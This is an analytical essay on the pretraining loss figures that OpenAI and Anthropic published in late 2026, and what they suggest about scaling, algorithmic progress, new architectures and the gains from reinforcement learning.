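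OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Software developers paid $75 for every million tokens the model read and $150 for every million it wrote, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, the company's standard model. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks". It did beat GPT-4o, by 62.5% to 38.2% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and by 36.7% to 9.3% on the AIME, a mathematics contest. But o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, scored 87.3% on the AIME. Karpathy thought GPT-4.5 was slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

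In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer API in July, because the new GPT-4.1 did similar work for much less money.

This was a poor commercial result but a muddled test of scaling, because GPT-4.5 had not gone through the large-scale RL for reasoning that models such as o3-mini had. In a recorded conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that data was becoming a tighter limit than compute. They also said that their favourite check on a model during pretraining was its loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which they knew was not on the internet.

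### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

Nineteen months later, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a series of measurements of that kind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of the company's models as a step towards safety limits that developers could share. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory.

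overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, early in 2026. It is far lower for GPT-6.2, and lower still for an unreleased model.

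GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released fourteen months later. GPT-4.5 was therefore the one clear advance in OpenAI's pretraining during that period, although the press had treated it as evidence that scaling had stalled. OpenAI had also greatly increased the compute for it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how much the decline in loss sped up in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the 13 models' losses, joined at a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the bend and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the unreleased model.

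That ratio is less certain than it looks. At the earlier rate, the fall over the whole period before the bend would total 0.07 to 0.09, about the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The later rate is based on less than a year of releases. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 since GPT-4 averages about 0.04 a year, and the 2026 pace is a little under four times that.

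Anthropic followed on 4 December with a curve from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, whose team fitted the 2020 scaling law. The curve appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct. According to Techkoll, METR attributes part of the contrast with OpenAI to the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

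This difference is the best evidence against a general wall in 2024. If all developers had run out of training text, or if scaling itself had stopped working for all of them, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too.

Neither loss curve tracks ability closely. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat, and it also found large gains on benchmarks between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2026 the reverse happened, with a break in OpenAI's loss but not in measured ability. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR finds no matching break in Epoch AI's index or its own, and suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers. The loss curves are therefore evidence about pretraining, but only weak evidence about how fast the products improved.

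### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling?

The simplest account is that OpenAI fixed problems with its pretraining. gw (2026) made this case in *gw's Shortform*, in reply to METR, and called it the "null hypothesis to beat". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI was also widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. In gw's reconstruction, the company first solved its problems and applied the improvements it had accumulated, then used the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime for one or more larger runs. There was time for this, since about five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 and outside estimates put a top-scale run at three or four months.

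The account fits the timing and explains why Anthropic's curve has no equally sharp bend. But it relies on Brockman, who was describing his own company's new model, and "two years of progress" is the sort of thing an executive would say about any launch. We can test the account, though. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow once it has caught up. However, overfeed.news reports that Pachocki considers a similar avalanche of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027.

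Larger runs are part of gw's account, and they could also explain the fall on their own. How much compute would that take? The Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 gives a rough idea, if it holds for code as it does for general text. The answer depends heavily on the floor. For a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, the effective compute needed is:

| Assumed floor | Effective compute, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
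| 0.30 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 19 |
| 0.60 | 71 |
| 0.70 | about 3,200 |

The last row is what the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 implies if its only cause was the roughly eightfold increase in compute that Epoch AI estimates. Pachocki expects models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so he presumably believes the real floor is lower. If OpenAI's largest runs had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, like Epoch AI's frontier trend, they would have been about 280 times as large by autumn 2026, enough to cover the first three rows without better methods. Ordinary scaling could therefore have produced the steep fall, but the calculation can't show that it did.

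Better methods and data are harder to test from outside. METR researchers spent 11 weeks on a related question at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself.

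That would count against larger runs as the explanation at Anthropic. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 once other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the basis for the estimate.

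The cause is also in dispute. In a late 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic could simply have gotten the gains from large-scale RL later. In any case, METR measured the abilities of finished models, so its result can't be applied to pretraining at OpenAI.

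The remaining explanations concern the measurement. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact, partly because the test text is code. Developers have shifted towards code in training, and a model that has read more code will predict it better without being better in general. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI also concedes it had only a small amount of held-out text, though its author doubts that this explains the shape.

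In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the point about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their base models' loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result about how capability improves at a fixed loss hardly changed whichever one he used.

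This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out. The 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and bigger models predict every kind of text better, so the three measures would correlate strongly across that range even if some developers had tilted their training towards code. A better test would compare successive models from one developer. OpenAI's loss is more direct evidence against the objection. A gradual shift towards code should have lowered the loss gradually, including in 2024 and 2025, when it was flat. The mix would have had to change suddenly to produce a sudden bend.

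The test set could also favour recent models if OpenAI's fixed sample includes code written by AI, which now writes much of the code at the leading companies. Models trained on similar output may predict such code unusually well. Scoring models separately on code that people wrote before AI assistants became common would show how large this effect is.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works in the opposite direction. OpenAI moved to a vocabulary about twice as large with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. A larger vocabulary might cut the same passage into 950 longer tokens. A model that predicts the passage equally well still has a total loss of 900, but its loss per token is now 0.947. Without a correction, the switch would have made models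 from GPT-4o onwards look worse than they were, and it could have hidden some improvement during the flat stretch. It can't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The repaired programme, together with larger runs, is the best supported of these explanations. It accounts for both the date of the bend and the difference between the two companies, and none of the others explains both well. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall came from the repair and how much from the larger runs.

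Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. This would help most because the plot would look different under each explanation.

| Main cause of the 2026 fall | What loss against compute would look like |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | The 2026 models lie far to the right of GPT-5.2, on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 |
| Better methods or data | The 2026 models lie below that curve, with a lower loss for the same compute |
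| A repaired programme | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lie above the curve or cluster near GPT-4's compute, and the 2026 models return to the trend |
| More code in training | The 2026 models drop below the curve on code, but much less on other text |
| Change of tokenizer | The jump disappears when loss is counted per byte of text |

OpenAI could easily publish some of this. Reporting loss per byte and testing on a second set of ordinary prose would require no new training. The compute figures are more sensitive, because rivals would learn from them how efficiently OpenAI trains.

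### Why loss can't rank the laboratories

The two companies' loss curves don't show who is ahead, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and Anthropic used a different dataset, and some text is easier to predict. In the Chinchilla fit, loss on general text can't fall below about 1.7, which is more than twice the loss OpenAI now reports. That limit doesn't apply to OpenAI's result, because code follows strict rules and repeats itself, so its lowest possible loss is much lower.

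Different floors also make it misleading to compare how fast losses fall. A fall of 0.1 removes a fifth of the reducible loss if that loss was 0.5, but five-sixths of it if it was only 0.12. Tokenizers add the distortion described above, which in the example was 0.05, a third of the difference between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model.

Differences in training data distort comparisons even when every developer uses the same test. A model scores better on text that resembles its training data, so a fixed test favors the developer whose data happens to be closest to it. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they trained small models on public datasets from different years. They thought it was obvious that they couldn't compare the models by loss on a fixed dataset, so they used ten benchmarks of ability instead and accepted noisier results.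 OpenAI's curve has the same weakness, even though it covers only one company, because the company's training data surely changed between 2022 and 2026.

Developers could also make loss misleading on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text containing a Z but may be perfectly capable otherwise. Developers have no obvious reason to do this today, but they would if regulators or agreements between companies set limits on loss.

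For a fair comparison, an outside body would need to measure the loss per byte of every company's base models on the same unpublished texts of several kinds. Ivanov's study shows that this is practical for open-weight models. For closed models, it would require the companies' cooperation, because they sell access to finished models but not to the underlying base models. Until that happens, outsiders can compare when and in which direction the curves bend, but not how high they are.

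### What this says about marginal returns

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of whether returns have diminished, but the compute used for the model with a loss of 0.76 is missing. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08 for about eight times the compute, on Epoch AI's estimates, or 0.088 per tenfold increase. At that rate, the further fall of 0.15, to 0.76, would have taken about 50 times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 10^27 FLOP. If the 0.76 model used more than that, each tenfold increase now lowers loss by less than it did in 2023, and if it used less, by more. Because the published losses are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from about 25 to 120 times GPT-4's compute, and an uncorrected change of tokenizer would move it higher.

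The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4's. If OpenAI's 0.76 model used no more compute than Grok 4, the company's return per tenfold increase in compute has risen since 2023. That would contradict the 2024 forecasts but not the scaling law, which describes a fixed way of training. Better data and methods can lower the whole curve while returns along it still diminish.

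Returns look worse by Ord's measure, the gain from each extra FLOP. The step to GPT-4 took less than 2×10^25 additional FLOP. For the later improvement to match that step's gain per FLOP, the 0.76 model could have used no more than about 2.6 times GPT-4's total compute, which would be remarkably efficient. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, each extra FLOP produced less than a fifth of the gain it did in the earlier step.

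For a company trying to catch up, the missing figure for training compute matters more than the shape of the curve. If OpenAI reached 0.76 with a run of 10^27 FLOP, a company with a tenth of the budget can't copy it soon. If OpenAI used 10^26 FLOP and a better training recipe, the same company could afford the run once it learned the recipe.

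## Separating the effect of compute from better data, methods and architectures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes RL as well as pretraining. Grok 4 used about five times as much. A follower that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP but can't match those Claude models must therefore be short of good data or methods.

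Anthropic's statement that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may not cover the largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than that. Other companies may also need more compute for the same result. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

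The compute used in one training run also excludes the compute spent developing its data, methods and architecture. A Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and machine-generated training data use so much of it.

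### Why a better model doesn't prove a return to compute

GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and, Epoch AI estimates, took roughly a fifth of the compute. Yet it scored slightly higher on the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, at 2.65 against 2.51. (That scale predates the ECI and uses different units.) OpenAI and xAI used different data and methods, so the comparison isn't evidence that compute makes models worse. The effect of data and methods is harder to notice when the model with more compute scores higher. When a company's new model uses five times the compute of its predecessor, it usually also has a year's worth of better data and methods behind it, but people credit the compute with the whole gain.

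Looking at many models doesn't remove the problem, because compute and release date rise together. The *Rosetta Stone* paper assumes that:

capability = k·ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the data and methods. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, it contributed k·ln(5) of that, and improvements in b contributed the rest. To turn the rest into a saving in compute, divide it by k and take the exponential. The answer depends enormously on k, which the frontier trend alone can't reveal:

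| Return to compute, k | Gain from compute | Left for data and methods | Implied yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 times |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5 times |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3 times |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It means that more of the gain came from better data and methods, and that a developer would have needed more extra compute to get the same gain without them.

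### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The oldest approach for language models is a regression on past models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and training token counts for more every year. It used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several estimates.

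The regression assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the regression can't separate the effects of the two. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that progress could be as much as nine times slower than the regression implies.

A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. This needs fewer assumptions, but there are usually only a handful of models to work with, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, the step from Grok 4 to GPT-5, taken literally, is a fivefold reduction in compute in one month, which would compound to about 240 million-fold over a year.

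Developers or academics can also train an old design and a new one on the same text, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. This isolates cause and effect better than any other method, because the researchers control what changes. But it is expensive, so the public experiments have used very small models.

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues took an index-based approach. They used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained with the same recipe. Within a generation, differences in capability should come from compute alone, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k, which averaged 0.168. They then found that b for frontier models rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives just under 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

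### Why the estimates differ so much

| Estimate | Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, updated data | Regression | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Regression | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Lines through similar models | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
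| Epoch AI's newsletter | Judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The last row is one author's best guess after reviewing the other rows, published in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He says his guess might change from day to day.

Uncertainty about k accounts for most of the width of the *Rosetta Stone* range. The first two LLaMA generations imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Their estimate also rises from sixfold to ninefold a year if they track the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

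Distillation makes some compute savings look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early small model trained on a larger model's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. A follower with access to a leader's outputs can save that much, but a leader can't use distillation to surpass its own best model. For this reason, the *Rosetta Stone* estimate excludes models known to be distilled.

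Analysts can also count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, gives the example of a company whose chips are only 40% busy in a larger cluster, down from 60%. If its engineers restore the old rate, the company may call this a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. But an outsider who estimated training compute from the number of chips will already have counted that gain as extra compute.

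These uncertainties determine whether Kaplan's claim that methods "dominated" fits the public evidence. If training compute grows fivefold a year, methods account for more than half of the growth in effective compute only if they improve more than fivefold too. Measured in logarithms, their share is 30% if they improve twofold, 53% if sixfold and 71% if fiftyfold. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, gives a guess of 60% or 80%. Kaplan is therefore probably right about the industry as well, but the published estimates alone wouldn't prove it. The case is stronger for Anthropic, since its compute per run was lower than outsiders had assumed.

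Efficiency gains can keep loss falling even if FLOP stop growing. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) treats each doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the compute in the scaling law. Under the Chinchilla fit, a sixfold gain in efficiency then removes 24% of the reducible loss a year, against 22% for fivefold growth in FLOP. (This assumes that an efficiency gain measured on benchmarks carries over to loss, which it may not.)

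The large estimates are hard to reconcile with what people have found by retraining small models. *Nature of LLM algorithmic progress* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a replica that matches it for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, and the essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of 100, or about 1.9 times a year. Its author guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, better learning algorithms 5, and better use of the chips 2.5. He says he has no experience training language models, but the total doesn't depend on how he splits it.

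### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han tested that division directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, at several levels of compute up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs to reduce noise.

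At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and improvements in model recipes were equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Multiplied together, the gains are 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year, the same rate as nanochat's.

The gains from better text and newer recipes were mostly independent. A formula that added the two gains together explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer with good text could therefore benefit from it without using the newest recipe.

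The data changed mainly in how it was selected. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on much more of the web, and its makers filtered it with a program trained to recognise text that improves models.

But 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10^26, and there are good reasons to expect a different split at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so junk text takes up room it needs for useful material, while a large model can tolerate messier text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a bigger collection of lower average quality. Leading developers make this shortage worse by training on up to 100 times more text than they would under the Chinchilla rule.

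The experiment probably understates the benefit of model improvements. Many of them prevent large runs from failing, by keeping the training adjustments from growing out of control or by fitting the model into the memory of thousands of chips. These problems rarely arise at 10^19 FLOP, so a method that makes a 10^26 FLOP run possible may save no compute at that smaller scale.

Both of these biases exaggerate the role of data, but two omissions understate it. Patel and Han didn't test machine-generated text, and they used no private data, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice tasks for RL. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter also notes that capability rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as the more likely explanation. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is good evidence about small models trained on public text.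 Applying it to Claude or GPT-6.2 would be wrong, and it's unclear whether doing so would overstate or understate the role of data.

### Methods that save more on bigger runs

Compute savings are about 1.9 times a year in small experiments, but three to 20 times a year in estimates that include large models. One explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old designs to test the earlier regression, which had implied that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team started with a small transformer and swapped out one modern component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching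 to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined model achieved only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for what they hadn't tested, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They then trained each design at a range of sizes. The important comparison was between the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and the LSTM, the standard design before it, which reads text one token at a time. After subtracting the floor, they found that loss fell with compute at these rates:

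- LSTM: C^(−0.067)
- transformer with its 2017 components: C^(−0.089)
- modern transformer: C^(−0.093)

A method that cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale shifts the whole scaling curve without changing its exponent. The transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's (0.089 versus 0.067), so its curve is steeper. To match a 2017-style transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The factor saved by using the transformer grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute.

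The paper extrapolates its estimates to the scale of 2023, which it takes as 1.3×10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the switch to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes help large runs more, and together they account for 88% of the total reduction, measured in logarithms.

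That total is uncertain because the models had at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation runs about 100,000 times beyond the largest of them. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. But the transformer's advantage grew within the range the team measured, from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

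*Algorithmic progress in language models* had used a regression to look for changes in the exponents and found them negligible. This conflicts with Gundlach's result less than it seems to, because 2017-style and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and only the switch from LSTMs changed it much.

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. The leader's saving is about 2.1 times the follower's, so its advantage, measured in LSTM compute, grows from 10 times to 21 times. The leader's reducible loss was 14% lower than the follower's before the switch and is 19% lower after it. If the switch had reduced both companies' compute needs by the same factor, the gap would have stayed at 14%.

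The lead in months needn't grow, however, because at fivefold yearly growth the follower still needs 17 months to reach the leader's present compute. The lead gets longer only if the follower doesn't know the method or can't discover it, and scale-dependent methods are hard to discover on a small budget. Some may do worse than existing methods in small tests. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company that can afford big experiments is less likely to reject a method that would work at large scale or adopt one that wouldn't.

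*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of scale dependence:

effective compute = min(A, T)·T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A follower whose T is below A gains nothing from better algorithms until it increases its training compute. The paper also suggests that Gundlach's result may have another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and could have found other methods if compute had stopped growing. Developers in China, who have fewer chips, have a strong reason to look for such methods.

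How much does scale dependence matter now? Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that it probably makes little difference to the rates of progress that AI companies measure. His subject is whether AI research could speed up without more chips, but the calculation is useful here too. With his invented numbers, it runs as follows:

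1. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026, using that year's better methods.
2. With the 2025 methods, matching the 2026 model would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The new methods appear to save a factor of 3.3.
3. The company then tests the 2026 methods at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP. Matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5×10^25, so the saving at a fixed scale is 2.5.

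The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Gundlach compared methods across more than a decade of growth in compute, so the same effect was much larger. Davidson's argument is convincing for a company comparing itself with last year, but less so for a follower, whose runs may be ten or a hundred times smaller. If his hypothetical saving kept changing with scale at the same rate, methods that gave the leader a 2.5-fold saving would give a follower training with 10^24 FLOP only a 1.4-fold saving.

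The real figures could be much smaller. All the companies in this comparison already use transformers, and the step from the 2017 transformer to the modern one barely changed the exponent. If those two exponents are accurate, a leader with ten times the compute gains only about 11% more from that step than a follower does. The strong evidence for scale dependence comes from the switch to transformers, which all these companies have already made. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how their new methods perform at the old scale, which would show whether the gains from recent methods depend more on scale.

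Compute also helps its owner through research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in methods as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, ten times the compute for experiments would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, but they show why compute can still matter when each training run uses little of it. Anthropic may need less compute for the final run partly because it used so much to find better training methods.

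### What the new architectures save

Some of the architectures that developers have adopted or proposed since the transformer reduce the computing resources needed for training, while others mainly reduce those needed to run a trained model.

**Mixture of experts** reduces the compute needed per token. A standard, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters count towards N in the formula C ≈ 6ND. According to a reader's comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, about one in eight parameters is active in GPT-4 and one in 30 in Kimi K2, Moonshot's open-weight model. At Kimi K2's ratio, a model with a trillion parameters uses about as much compute per token as a dense model with 33 billion.

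Mixture of experts reduces training compute by much less than 30-fold, because a parameter that is usually idle contributes less than one that is always used. Gundlach and colleagues take a factor of two from earlier studies, and *Nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests three for the more refined version in DeepSeek-V3. Gundlach's team treats the saving as the same at every scale, which would lower the curve without changing its slope. But Krajewski and colleagues (2024) found in scaling experiments that the advantage over dense models grew with size. If that continues at the frontier, mixture of experts favours the leaders. Google researchers published its modern form in 2017, and open-weight developers have since published many of the refinements.

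**Sparse attention** reduces the compute needed to process long texts. In the attention step, a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, uses a quick scoring step to choose 2,048 earlier tokens and applies full attention only to those. At a length of 128,000 tokens, the main attention step makes about 60 times fewer comparisons, though the scoring step still scans all the earlier tokens. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it released the model. But prices are only a rough measure of cost, and this cut is weak evidence of savings in pretraining, much of which uses shorter passages.

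**Linear attention** replaces the growing list of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, which the model updates as it reads. The compute per token stays the same however long the text is, but the summary can lose details. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, therefore uses linear attention in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. This reduced the memory needed for long texts by up to 75% and made generation up to six times as fast at a million tokens. Moonshot measured a much smaller saving in training compute, a factor of about 1.16.

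Both kinds of attention came from followers. Their savings grow with the length of the text, not with the size of the training run. They lower the pretraining curve slightly at most, and nobody has shown that they make it steeper. They may matter more in RL and long reasoning, where models write very long texts.

**Looped transformers**, also called recurrent-depth transformers, pass each token through the same layers several times, which gives a model the depth of a larger one without storing more parameters. ByteDance's Ouro models (2025), with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched conventional models of up to 12 billion on a range of benchmarks. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so the larger version uses roughly as much compute per token as a conventional model with 10 billion parameters. That is at most about 1.2 times less than a 12-billion-parameter model uses, so most of the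 saving is in memory. The comparison also doesn't hold training data constant, and the models are too small to show whether looping changes the slope of the scaling curve.

| Architecture | Main saving | Measured size | Effect on the pretraining curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Training and running costs | 2 to 3 times less training compute | Lower, and possibly steeper |
| Sparse attention | Cost of long texts | API prices down by more than half | Little evidence of a change |
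| Linear attention | Memory and time for long texts | 75% less memory, up to 6 times faster | Slightly lower, by 1.16 times |
| Looped layers | Memory for parameters | About a quarter of the parameters | No clear change |

Because these designs are published, they can favour one side for only a limited time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers and use the same methods in their own, larger runs. Followers can't do the same with methods the leaders keep secret, and Kaplan disclosed the result of Anthropic's methods but not the methods themselves.

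## Measuring what reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index has recently gained 14 points a year, so the gap is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress. Most of it probably comes from RL and from the longer answers that RL teaches a model to write. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes.

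### From text predictor to reasoning model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version of RL for reasoning, using mathematics problems:

1. Draw a batch of 48 problems.
2. Have the model write 16 separate attempts at each one, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before the solution.
3. Mark each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
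4. Subtract the average mark for that problem from each attempt's mark, and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. Adjust the parameters to make every token in the above-average attempts more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely, with a cap on the size of the change.
6. Repeat with the updated model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

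If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, training makes checking more common, and nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Answers also tend to grow longer, and Khatri's team had to cut off attempts that ran too long.

Developers could at first increase RL compute many times over without adding much to total training compute, because they had used so little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total by only about a third, but another tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by about 3.5. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold, and report a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed RL compute about as large as pretraining compute, though its axis had no numbers.

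### Comparing models with the same loss

Kaplan's December 2026 post includes a natural experiment. Pretraining loss, Kaplan points out, doesn't depend on RL, so models with equal loss should differ mainly in what happened afterwards. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
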